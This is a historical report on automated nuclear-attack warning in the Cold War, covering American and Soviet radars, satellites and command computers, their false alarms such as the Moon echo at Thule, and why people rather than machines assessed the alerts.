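# Automated Warning of Nuclear Attack in the Cold War and Why Humans Had to Assess It

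## Why warning of a surprise attack mattered and how little time it gave

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built a network of radars, satellites and computers to detect a nuclear attack soon after it began. Machines did much of this work by detecting missiles and aircraft, calculating where they were heading and sending alarms to military command posts. No public evidence shows that either state set up its missiles to launch automatically in response to an alarm. Officers or political leaders first had to judge whether the attack was real, a step this report calls human assessment. They had only minutes to do so, and the equipment sometimes reported attacks that were not happening.

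The urgency came from deterrence, the strategy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that at its peak the Soviet arsenal alone held tens of thousands of warheads, with thousands of them on alert for use at short notice. Such numbers can make retaliation seem certain, and many Western commentators of the 1950s assumed it was, even though arsenals were far smaller then.

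### Why a large arsenal was not enough

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that deterrence depends on the force a country still has after the enemy has attacked it, and that these commentators were counting the wrong thing. Albert Wohlstetter worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He was responding to the journalist Richard Rovere's remark that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to hold off an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, each bomber would have only about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

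Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for any force meant to strike back. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, get a decision to retaliate and pass it on, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there, and destroy its targets. Early warning helps with survival and the decision, but it can also make peacetime operation harder by producing false alarms, which Wohlstetter included among the problems of that first hurdle.

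A nuclear force that a single attack could destroy was dangerous in a crisis because it gave the enemy a reason to strike. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* called a vulnerable Strategic Air Command (SAC, which ran the American bombers and later the land-based missiles) "an urgent invitation". In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could reason their way into war, each driven mainly by fear of the other's fear. Good warning on both sides should reduce this danger, because neither country gains much by striking first if the other can launch its bombers and missiles in time. Podvig (1994) credits warning with having had this effect.

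Bombers were the early worry because a single warhead could destroy a squadron on its airfield. With a few minutes' notice, the squadron could take off. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed raising the share of B-52 bombers on 15-minute ground alert from a third to a half (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*). Missiles in silos (hardened underground launch tubes) seemed safer until Soviet missiles became more accurate and could carry several warheads each. In March 1971 the Defense Department expected this threat to the silos by the mid-1970s, while the intelligence agencies expected it later in the decade at the earliest, according to declassified papers in *Launch on Warning* (edited by Burr, 2001).

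A surprise attack could also be a decapitating strike, which targets the people with authority to order retaliation and the communications that carry their orders, so that nobody can launch the missiles that survive. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes Soviet concern about such a strike by the United States. American officials were not confident either. David Packard, a senior Pentagon official who left in 1972, conceded that the United States "might not be able to respond at all to a surprise attack" because its control over its forces was so weak.

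### From hours to minutes

Intercontinental bombers need many hours to reach their targets, which left time to respond to a warning. In 1960, planners at the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, thought that the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars across the Arctic edge of North America, would give leaders enough time to decide and to get SAC's bombers airborne. Those bombers could also turn back. Under a procedure that President Eisenhower approved in 1958, crews could take off on warning, circle at set points in the Arctic and go no further without a new order, so a false alarm would do little more than waste fuel and strain nerves.

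Nobody could recall a missile after launch, and a land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) took only about 30 minutes to travel between the Soviet Union and the United States. The first American missile-warning radars, in service from the early 1960s, gave about 15 minutes of usable warning because they detected missiles only partway through their flight. From the early 1970s, satellites that detected the heat of rocket exhaust increased the warning to between 25 and 30 minutes.

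A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) could undo most of that gain. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress of how to protect a new missile, estimated that an SLBM fired from near the American coast would reach coastal targets such as Washington in 5 to 10 minutes and the centre of the country in 8 to 15. Radars covering the coasts gave 3 to 7 minutes' notice. Early SLBMs were too inaccurate to threaten large numbers of missile silos, but command posts, radars and airfields were much easier to destroy.

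Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator in November 1961 that a quarter of an hour was enough time to assess the warning, confer with the president, send the order and launch every bomber on alert and some of the Atlas missiles. Burr has doubts, since crews could not fire the cumbersome Atlas quickly unless it was already fuelled. The solid-fuel Minuteman missile made the claim more plausible. In October 1962 the Air Force told Kennedy that the first twenty Minutemen, once on normal alert, could all leave their silos in thirty seconds.

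### One attack, minute by minute

Between an enemy launch and a reply, people or machines must detect the missiles, assess whether the report is true, decide what to do and execute the decision. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a schedule for an attack by Russian ICBMs. Bruce Blair had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and became the best-known critic of rapid launch. His schedule describes the recent American procedure, but the flight time was the same in the Cold War, and the chain of steps closely resembles that of the early 1970s.

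| Minutes after launch | What happens | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' exhaust and send the data to command posts | Detecting |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack | Assessing |
| 4–10 | Officers alert the president, connect advisers and brief the president on the threat and the options | Assessing, deciding |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the likely targets | Detecting, assessing |
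| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Deciding |
| 17–20 | The president states a choice and proves their identity with a code; the Pentagon sends the launch order | Deciding, executing |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals | Executing |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos | Executing |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | |

The president has about seven minutes to think, and the radar evidence arrives during that time. A president who waits until minute 15 for the full radar picture has two minutes left. This is close to what officials believed at the time. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that a decision to retaliate would have to be made in three to seven minutes. The schedule also assumes that everyone joins the conference in time, but Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes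 fail to do so, in exercises and in real events.

Submarines near the coast could cut the warning to a few minutes. In one scenario from the Office of Technology Assessment, satellites and coastal radars show at minute 5 that missiles will hit Washington at minute 10. Without prior arrangements, the airborne command post loses contact with the president and no launch order comes. In a second version, the president is reached at minute 5, authorises a launch on condition that Washington is destroyed, chooses a response and stays on the line until it goes dead. Detectors confirm the explosions at minute 12, and the crew of the aircraft carries out the order at minute 15. The office estimated that the time available for a decision could range from 20 minutes to none.

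### Three responses and what they ask of the sensors

*Launch on warning* means firing missiles on sensor data alone, before any enemy warhead explodes. American planners often called it "launch under attack". The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically (National Security Archive, 2019), although some writers used "launch under attack" only for a launch that waits for the first explosions. Launch on warning requires the most capable warning system of any response, because sensors must detect the attack almost at once and leaders must be able to trust the data without any physical damage to confirm it. Much of its appeal was that the missiles themselves needed little protection. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the necessary equipment would cost billions of dollars, compared with tens of billions for other ways of keeping the new missile safe.

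So warning was, among other things, a cheap substitute for missiles that could survive an attack. But according to one witness, McNamara was furious when a general praised a proposed warning satellite for this reason, and swore that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minutemen. Launch on warning nonetheless became an option in the American war plan in October 1979. Two years later President Reagan directed that the country should not rely on it irrevocably, but should leave Soviet planners unsure what the United States would do.

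*Launch from under attack* was a Soviet option to fire back after the first warheads had exploded, while the rest were still on their way. Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s, explained the distinction in handwritten notes published by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019). Under this option, early warning gives leaders time to prepare a reply, but they cannot order it until explosions confirm that the attack is real. A false alarm from a radar or satellite is therefore much less dangerous, but the missiles and the command system have to work while nuclear weapons explode around them.

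*Retaliation after ride-out* means absorbing the whole attack and striking back with whatever survives. It requires launchers and commanders that can survive the attack, and it gives commanders the most time to find out what has happened. Khromov wrote that Soviet planners treated it as the primary option for that reason, and because its requirements were easier to meet than those of launch from under attack. It depends less on early warning than the other two responses do, though warning still helps bombers take off and leaders move. A government can reverse both steps if the alarm turns out to be false.

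### Tactical and strategic warning

The warning described so far is *tactical warning*, notice from sensors that an attack has begun. *Strategic warning* is notice that an enemy is preparing to attack. It comes from intelligence, such as reports that nuclear forces are dispersing or that units are going on higher alert. It is valuable because it can arrive days ahead, but it depends on judging the enemy's intentions, which a government can easily get wrong.

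Strategic warning also tempts a government to act first. The first unified American war plan, of 1960, included an option to strike pre-emptively. Kennedy heard in 1963 that Soviet retaliation for such a strike could still cause 30 million American casualties, and concluded that pre-emption was "not possible for us". Milder precautions also carry risks. Moving the president to an airborne command post during a crisis would make the leadership harder to kill, but the Office of Technology Assessment warned that the news could heighten tension and start a panic. Planners therefore paid most attention to the "bolt from the blue", an attack with no strategic warning, because it placed the greatest demands on the sensors, though it was not necessarily the most likely way for a war to start.

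### Missed attacks and false alarms

Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, illustrates two ways a warning system can fail. It can mistake a bomber for a seagull, so that nobody reacts to a real attack, or a seagull for a bomber, which may lead the defender to start the war. Money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but with a given system, making one less likely usually makes the other more likely.

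The designers of the early missile-warning radars had to set an alarm threshold, which Wainstein and colleagues describe as a compromise between reporting every conceivable attack and keeping false alarms rare. They suggest a reasonable goal was to detect, with high confidence, an attack by more than about 2 to 15 ICBMs. A lone missile might then have raised no alarm, which was tolerable if the fear was a massive strike.

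*Dual phenomenology*, the rule that two sensors using different physical effects should both indicate an attack before anyone believes it, has a similar result. False alarms fall because infrared satellites and radars are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. But the failure of either sensor can hide a real attack, and waiting for both takes time. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, explains in *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015) that Russia's satellites could show where missiles came from and how many there were, but only the radars could show where they were going.

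In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, wrote that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. He expected the new satellites to do better, with perhaps one false alarm a year. That rate is respectable if people check the alarms, but a satellite that could fire missiles by itself might start a war within about a year.

### What a machine could take over

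A country can automate any of the four functions without automating the others. Both countries automated detection first, the United States with air-defence computers in the 1950s and the Soviet Union later with radars and satellites. Execution can be almost as automated, as the thirty-second Minuteman launch suggests, while a person still decides whether to go to war.

Assessment is harder. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that electronic faults tend to be random, so a broken sensor will seldom produce something that looks like a plausible Soviet attack, and several different sensors will hardly ever produce the same one. People are good at correcting errors, but they also make highly structured ones, such as loading the tape of a simulated attack into the wrong computer. The office thought the risk was greatest when a person makes that kind of mistake and the machine has little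 ability to correct it.

Even the decision on how to respond could be automated, or at least made in advance. The office described an arrangement in which the president would choose a response to each pattern of warning data beforehand, and that response would go ahead unless the president stopped it. Engineers could wire the whole set of responses into the missile force, or the crew of an airborne command post could carry out encrypted instructions without knowing what they were about to order.

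## What the United States automated, from air defence to missile warning

The United States automated its defences against bombers first. In 1953 the Air Force hired the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build an experimental network on Cape Cod. Engineers connected several radars to Whirlwind I, an early digital computer. They worked out how to turn radar sightings into digital signals, send them over special lines and store them in the computer, so that a commander could call up a current picture of the air battle. Wainstein and colleagues describe how this experiment grew into SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which the National Security Council ordered in January 1954.

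SAGE relied on separate radars to detect aircraft. Transmitters sent the coordinates to a regional direction centre, where a large IBM computer combined the reports into tracks and helped guide interceptors towards their targets. Officers decided which aircraft were hostile and how to fight them. SAGE saved time after detection because staff no longer had to pass reports by voice and plot them by hand, but it did not increase the warning time.

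The Air Force also wanted SAGE to assign targets to the Army's anti-aircraft guns and missiles. The Army's commander objected that this would weaken his weapons, while fighter crews were convinced that Army gunners shot at anything in the air. In June 1956 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson gave SAGE control of every air-defence weapon, but let the Army relay the commands through its own automated system, Missile Master.

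By the time the Air Force finished SAGE in December 1961, ballistic missiles had become the main threat. SAGE could do nothing against them, and its conspicuous blockhouses were easy targets. The Air Force had hoped to put smaller, transistorised computers underground, but it cancelled the plan in March 1960 after the Defense Department objected to the cost.

### The DEW Line and its alarms

Warning of bombers had to come from much further north. The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, which the Air Force took over from its builders in August 1957, had 57 main sites about 50 miles apart near the 69th parallel. Its planners wanted at least two hours' notice of an attack by supersonic bombers. One type of radar searched out to about 160 nautical miles, and another filled the gaps at low altitude. Both automatically set off a sound and a visual signal when they detected something.

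Operators then reported the target to the air-defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, which assessed the report and alerted SAC and the Pentagon. In the 1950s, officers at the headquarters could use air-defence weapons as soon as they positively identified the intruders as enemy aircraft, but SAC's bombers needed a further order to make a nuclear strike.

From May to September 1958, SAC tested the line by flying 12 of its aircraft through it 73 times, at heights from 2,000 to 45,000 feet. The search radars detected every flight, and the American and Canadian command centres properly received 71 of the reports. The automatic alarms were far less reliable, with false alarms outnumbering real ones on both types of radar. The low-altitude radars sometimes produced four false alarms a minute, and their operators lost confidence in them. The search radars set off about 9,750 alarms, most of them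 false, and investigators suspected that clouds, ice and electronic interference were the causes.

In the line's early months, as much as 98 percent of its traffic south to Colorado Springs arrived garbled. Engineers had largely fixed this by the end of 1958.

### Radars that calculated where a missile would land

A bomber can change course, so a radar has to keep following it. A ballistic missile coasts along a predictable arc once its engines stop, so a computer can estimate where it will land from a few accurate positions. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) relied on this. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's official study for the Air Defense Command, explains how the system worked.

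The first station, at Thule in Greenland, had four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each antenna sent out two fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile rising over the Arctic would cross the lower beam and then the upper one. The computer used these crossings to estimate the missile's path and predict its point of impact to within about 300 miles. That was accurate enough to show that North America was the target, but not to tell an attack on Washington from one on New York.

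Steerable radars that could follow a single object were supposed to improve the forecast and reduce false alarms. To save money, the Air Force opened Thule without one. A second station followed at Clear, Alaska, in 1961, and a third at Fylingdales in England in 1963. Fylingdales could also give Britain four minutes' warning of shorter-range missiles.

Strategic Air Command based the 15-minute alert for its bombers on the warning time that the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System gave. As many as 200 of the bombers could take off in the busiest minute, according to Wainstein and colleagues.

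The data went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado Springs that processed and assessed warnings. Screens there showed the calculated launch and impact areas, the minutes left until the next impact and an index of how serious the threat was. The equipment normally produced all this without human help and sent nearly the same display to SAC and the Pentagon, but people had to decide whether to believe it. SAC had wanted to be one of the main recipients of the data, but Air Force headquarters rejected plans for a direct feed from the radars, so SAC would get its data through NORAD.

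### The Moon over Thule

Thule began limited operations at the start of October 1960. On 5 October its radars picked up the Moon rising over the horizon, and the alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest at the time.

The radars had a range of only about 2,500 nautical miles, but an echo from the Moon, nearly a quarter of a million miles away, could look like one from an object a few thousand miles away. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of a pulse. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. The equipment can match the late echo to a recent pulse and calculate too short a distance.

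Ray reports that the object crossed the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. A missile would have covered that distance much faster, since its whole flight lasts only about half an hour. The computer also predicted no point of impact, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues add that SAC did the same.

Other accounts are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on the runways. The computer scientist Borning (1987) writes in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that the system reported a massive attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* notes that sources disagree about whether the officers were calm or close to panic.

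The two official histories are more reliable on what the equipment showed. Neither mentions 99.9 percent, which may be a loose rendering of the top alarm level. They are less reliable on the mood in the command post, because military historians may be inclined to make officers look composed. Still, both studies were classified when they were written, so they were not meant to reassure the public.

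Engineers modified the system so that echoes from the Moon no longer reached the computer. Vehicles near the antennas and test equipment at the site then caused more false alarms, but these signals appeared in only one fan, and NORAD's staff again did not take them for an attack. The Air Force fitted suppressors to the vehicles and confined the test equipment to shielded rooms. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms in both fans at Thule and Clear, until engineers modified the system again in July 1961.

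In 1957 the Air Force had required a network that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. Engineers learned only by running the radars that the Moon, the vehicles and the satellites also caused false alarms. The satellites were especially difficult because they were real objects that crossed both radar fans, as a missile would. Comparing the two fans could expose electrical noise, but it was much less help with satellites.

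The Air Force declared Thule ready for automatic operation on 30 January 1961, almost four months after the Moon alarm. If the highest alarm level had been connected to a launch system on the station's opening day, the Moon would have triggered a launch signal within a week. A computer could also have rejected the Moon alarm if its program had required a predicted impact before raising the alarm to the highest level. But somebody would have had to think of that rule in advance, whereas the people at NORAD could notice the missing prediction at the time.

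Wainstein and colleagues concluded that the United States depended almost totally on advanced technology for warnings, but that human decision-makers were "not fully prepared to accept" the implications of those warnings. The record at Thule suggests that their reluctance was sensible.

### Detecting explosions and launches

Losing contact with a radar station could be alarming too. Fishing trawlers sometimes cut the submarine cables that carried BMEWS data, so if the line from Thule went dead, the cause might be a trawler or a bomb. The Bomb Alarm System helped to tell the two apart. It covered 97 places in the continental United States, including SAC bases, as well as the BMEWS stations at Thule and Clear. Three optical sensors within 11 miles of each place were designed to detect the thermal flash of a nuclear explosion. Telegraph lines carried their signals to six control centres, which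 could show commanders the location, strength and pattern of the explosions.

The system could confirm that an attack was real, but it gave no warning before impact. Commanders still had to decide what the pattern of explosions meant. The Air Force accepted the equipment in February 1961 and later had trouble with breakdowns and false alarms. The system also relied on the public electricity supply, which a nuclear attack would probably knock out.

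To get more time, the Air Force had to detect missiles soon after launch. The Missile Defense Alarm System (MIDAS) was meant to do this with infrared scanners on satellites, which would pick up the heat of a missile's exhaust as the missile rose above the atmosphere. The radio link could not carry full infrared images, so each satellite would transmit only the time and place of a suspected launch. People on the ground would have had little to assess, because the equipment in orbit would already have selected the signals that looked like missiles.

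MIDAS never became a reliable warning system. The first launch, in February 1960, failed. The second satellite reached orbit that May, but its attitude control and then its transmissions broke down. Several later satellites lost power within days or weeks, and sunlight on clouds set off false detections of missile exhaust. Each satellite also passed over the Soviet Union only briefly, so constant coverage would have needed a dozen or more working at once. But a satellite launched in May 1963 detected a series of American missile tests, which showed that the idea could work.

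An over-the-horizon radio system filled part of the gap. Transmitters on one side of the Soviet Union and China sent signals to receivers on the other, bouncing them between the ground and the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. A missile passing through that layer disturbed the signals. Wainstein and colleagues report that the system detected 198 of 210 Soviet ICBM test launches in 1966 and 1967. It could give warning five to seven minutes after launch, but only rough estimates of the missiles' number and launch sites. It entered service in 1968, and the Air Force retired it in 1974.

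By then the Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites had taken over the job planned for MIDAS. The first operational one was launched in 1971. They also detect the infrared light from missile exhaust, and Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that they do this by looking down at the Earth's surface. This lets them spot launches almost anywhere, but it also puts sunlit clouds and other bright sources in the same view as the missiles.

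Wainstein and colleagues argue that the main attraction of DSP was better information rather than the dozen or so minutes it added to the warning of an ICBM attack. In exercises with the older sensors, leaders had learned little except that many warheads were on the way, and roughly when and where they would land. Yet under the American war plan they had to choose whether to strike only nuclear forces, add other military targets, or add cities as well, and whether to spare the government in Moscow. DSP was expected to show where an attack came from, how large it was and what it seemed to be aimed at. People would still have to judge the enemy's intentions, but computers would supply much of the evidence.

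### The computers in Cheyenne Mountain

In 1966 NORAD opened an underground command post in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, and began planning better computers for it almost immediately. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the result. The system, called 427M, had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, divided into three segments:

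- The Communications System Segment received data from the sensors, put messages into the right format and sent them on, both inside the mountain and to other command posts. GAO called it the most critical part of 427M because it controlled all communications. One computer handled the live data while another ran as a backup.
- The NORAD Computer System processed and displayed missile warnings, aircraft tracks and reports of nuclear explosions. It also handled less urgent work such as personnel and supply records.
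- The Space Computational Center tracked more than 4,000 objects in orbit and predicted when they would fall. This mattered for missile warning because, as the early trouble at Thule and Clear had shown, a radar could mistake a satellite for an attack.

In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff told NORAD to use the standard Honeywell machines of the military's worldwide command network instead of the computers it wanted. Borning notes that Honeywell had designed that series mainly for batch processing, in which a computer works through a queue of jobs. Warning data, however, must be processed immediately. NORAD's programmers spent nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of their resources, trying to make the standard software work in real time. NORAD also had to postpone 49 warning requirements because the machines lacked capacity, and it tracked most objects in space with less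 accurate methods than it had planned.

NORAD started using 427M in 1979, but the system was not due to reach its formal initial capability until November 1981, five years late. The Air Force's inspector general reviewed nine projects for warning sensors and command centres and counted only two as failures because they did not meet their users' needs. These were 427M and the FSS-7, a coastal radar for detecting SLBMs.

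### One attack through the network in 1980

False alarms from 427M in 1979 and 1980 led the Senate Armed Services Committee to ask two of its members to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how the network would have responded to a real attack.

If the Soviet Union launched an ICBM from its own territory and an SLBM from a submarine off the American coast, the satellites would detect both soon after launch. Computers would compare the infrared signature of each missile's exhaust with those recorded from earlier Soviet missiles. A close match would need attention but would not prove a launch, because natural events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar.

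Radars then search for the missiles themselves, giving the network a second kind of physical evidence. PAVE PAWS, a new radar on the east and west coasts, should detect a submarine-launched ballistic missile within minutes of launch. This phased-array radar steers its beam electronically instead of turning an antenna, so it can search a wide area and follow several objects at once.

BMEWS detects the ICBM several minutes after PAVE PAWS detects the SLBM. Late in its flight, the ICBM comes into view of PARCS, a powerful radar in North Dakota that the Army built for a missile defence system it later shut down. PARCS detects the attack too late to add much warning time, but it can help show what the warheads will hit.

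Computers use the radar tracks to predict where and when the missiles will land. The results appear automatically at four command posts: NORAD, SAC, the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. If the data are threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts confer, and NORAD's commander judges whether North America is in danger.

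The posts do not all receive the same raw data, however:

| Sensor | What it detects | How the data reach SAC and the NMCC |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | ICBMs and SLBMs shortly after launch | Directly, and also through NORAD |
| PAVE PAWS | SLBMs off the east and west coasts, within minutes of launch | Directly, and also through NORAD |
| Two older radars in the southern United States | SLBMs from the Gulf of Mexico | Only through NORAD |
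| BMEWS | ICBMs partway through their flight | Only through NORAD |
| PARCS | ICBMs near the end of their flight | Only through NORAD |

For an SLBM launched off the east or west coast, SAC and the NMCC could compare NORAD's results with their own calculations from satellite and PAVE PAWS data. GAO later told Congress that the other command centres used different hardware and software from NORAD's 427M system, so a fault in NORAD's computers was unlikely to affect both sets of results. The check was weaker for an ICBM. SAC received satellite data directly but depended on NORAD for radar data, as it had since Air Force headquarters rejected a direct feed from BMEWS in 1960.

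NORAD tested its lines to the other posts by continuously sending messages over them. In early 1980 these test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles, so they differed from a report of an attack by only a few digits.

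## What the Soviet Union automated in its radars, satellites and command posts

The Soviet Union also began by automating its defences against bombers. In February 1955 the Council of Ministers ordered work on Uragan-1, a system for intercepting fast American and British aircraft. Ground radars would feed a digital computer that plotted the intruders and calculated an interception course, and a data link would send steering commands to the fighter's autopilot. The pilot could still take over from the autopilot during the interception.

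The Soviet Union developed missile warning later than the United States did. The first Soviet warning radars were modified satellite-tracking radars (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*), and their main job at first was probably to alert the missile defences around Moscow. Engineers had no plan for a complete warning network until about 1972. Under that plan, satellites and over-the-horizon radars would detect missiles just after launch, and ordinary radars would detect them again as they approached Soviet territory.

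### Radars on the border

The Dnestr-M was the first of the warning radars. In 1963 and 1964 the Soviet Union began building two, at Olenegorsk near Murmansk and at Skrunda in Latvia, to detect ICBMs from the United States and SLBMs from the Norwegian and North Seas. Each had two fixed antennas about 200 metres long. The radar swept its beam from side to side by changing the signal's frequency, but could not steer it up or down.

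Its range was about 2,500 kilometres, according to Pozdeev (2019). The American radars at Thule could reach almost twice as far. Pozdeev (2019), *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"), is a memorial volume for General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence and space-defence troops from 1967 to 1986, and it includes his own recollections.

According to TWZ's *Take A Rare Look Inside Russia's Doomsday Ballistic Missile Warning System*, the network became operational on 15 February 1971, with the two radars and a command post at Solnechnogorsk, outside Moscow. Viktor Panchenko, who became chief engineer of the Murmansk site in late 1969, recalls in Pozdeev's book that the radar had passed its tests but could not work normally with the command post because equipment for synchronising their clocks was late. Votintsev did not count the system as fully operational until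 1976.

By then the military was adding the Dnepr, an improved radar of the same family, at sites from Ukraine to Siberia. The new radars extended coverage to the North Atlantic, the eastern Mediterranean and parts of the Pacific and Indian Oceans. One group went on duty in October 1976 and a second in January 1979.

The command post also received a new computer, the 5E66, and a notification system called Krokus. *Эпоха «классической» ракетно-космической обороны* ("The Era of 'Classical' Missile and Space Defence"; Gavrilin, 2008), a history by a veteran of the programme, dates this upgrade to 1976. Krokus terminals showed the most senior officers how large a possible attack was and where the warheads would probably land, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited. They did much the same job as the displays that NORAD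 sent to SAC and the Pentagon.

Soviet engineers also had to stop satellites from setting off false alarms, as had happened at Thule and Clear. In 1974 they linked the warning radars to the centre that tracked objects in space. Gavrilin writes that the centre's catalogue of known objects let the system reject the tracks of satellites falling out of orbit, which made false alarms much less likely.

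The third radar, the Daryal, was far more powerful. Its transmitter and receiver stood in separate buildings about a kilometre apart, and it steered its beams electronically, as PAVE PAWS did. Panchenko says it could detect small warheads up to 6,000 kilometres away and follow about 100 single targets at once. It had more than 300,000 electronic units, compared with about 25,000 in a Dnepr.

The first two Daryals, at Pechora in northern Russia and Gabala in Azerbaijan, started work in 1984 and 1985, five years late. At Pechora, a type of cable in the transmitter kept failing. While officials argued about who should replace it, one of the failures started a fire that shut the radar down for several months.

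The Soviet Union never finished the rest of the Daryal network. One radar, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which required new radars of this kind to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and promised to demolish the radar. That left a gap in coverage to the north-east. Podvig thinks the gap was tolerable, because only American SLBMs in the Pacific could exploit it, and they were unsuited to destroying Soviet missiles in a first strike.

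### The radars that Votintsev turned down

The over-the-horizon radars were the biggest disappointment of the 1972 plan. Like the American system, they bounced radio waves off the ionosphere, but they had to detect an echo from about 10,000 kilometres away, whereas the American receivers picked up a signal sent one way. The radars were near Chernobyl and Komsomolsk-on-Amur, and signals from the one near Chernobyl also had to pass through the Arctic ionosphere, which is often disturbed.

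Votintsev chaired the commission that tested them. An early mathematical model gave them a 40 percent chance of detecting a single missile and a 90 percent chance of detecting a mass launch. He doubted the model and insisted on recalibrating it. After recalibration, the estimated chance of detection was 10 to 20 percent for a single missile, 40 to 50 percent for a small group, and close to 100 percent for a mass launch.

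That last figure is less reassuring than it might seem, even for a country that mainly feared a mass launch. Votintsev also says that the radars detected such a launch reliably only when the ionosphere was favourable, and that a radar could have targets in view and lose them an hour later. Despite pressure from the commission that oversaw the arms industry, he refused to accept either radar for the warning system.

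### Looking past the edge of the Earth

This left the satellites of the Oko ("eye") system as the only dependable way to detect a launch as it happened. Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day in an elongated orbit, its altitude ranging from about 600 to 39,700 kilometres. Near the top of one of the two daily orbits, the American missile fields lay close to the edge of the Earth as viewed from the satellite. Once a missile rose high enough, its hot exhaust would appear beyond that edge, against cold, dark space.

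Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, works out when this is possible. Imagine a line from the satellite to the missile that continues out the other side. The background is dark only if the line passes above the clouds. This sets a limit on α, the height of the satellite above the horizon, measured as an angle from the missile:

cos α = (Earth's radius + height of the clouds) / (Earth's radius + height of the missile)

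With an Earth radius of 6,378 kilometres, clouds at 10 kilometres and a missile whose engines stop at 200 kilometres, the limit is about 14 degrees. In his later paper, Podvig uses 12 degrees for a Minuteman and calculates that each satellite could watch the missile fields for about six hours a day. Continuous coverage therefore required at least four satellites. The designers planned for nine so that their coverage would overlap.

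The American DSP satellites looked down at the Earth from geostationary orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and stays above the same point on the equator. The two designs had different weaknesses:

| | American DSP | Soviet Oko |
|---|---|---|
| Background to the missile's exhaust | The Earth's surface and clouds | Dark space |
| Viewing time | Continuous for each satellite | About six hours a day for each satellite |
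| Launches covered | ICBMs and SLBMs | ICBMs from American bases and some Chinese ones |
| Main difficulties | Telling exhaust from sunlit clouds and other bright sources | Sunlight in the detector, precise aim, and the number of satellites needed |

Looking along the edge of the Earth simplified detection but made the satellite harder to operate. Launch sites across a strip of land 3,000 kilometres wide all fell within about a tenth of a degree of the satellite's view, so it had to aim more precisely than that, using the stars. Around sunset, the low sun could also shine straight into the detector, which Podvig estimates could cut a satellite's useful watch to less than three hours. Overlapping watches made it less likely that direct sunlight or reflections from clouds would dazzle every satellite at once. But sunlight could still cause the computers on the ground to raise a false alarm,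 as it did in September 1983.

Western writers usually attributed the Soviet design to a lack of good infrared detectors. Podvig agrees this was one reason but doubts it was the main one, since a geostationary satellite can also look past the edge of the Earth. When the programme began, the Soviet Union had never launched a geostationary satellite, but its Molniya communications satellites had used elongated orbits since 1965. A geostationary satellite looking straight down on the United States would also have been out of sight of any Soviet ground station. Early Soviet warning satellites lasted only about two years, so the more expensive launches to geostationary orbit were poor value.

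The designers deliberately left out SLBMs because they did not think SLBMs alone could seriously threaten the Soviet strategic forces. A second generation of satellites, which could detect launches from the sea by looking down at the Earth, arrived only in 1991. Hendrickx reports in *EKS* that many of these satellites failed early.

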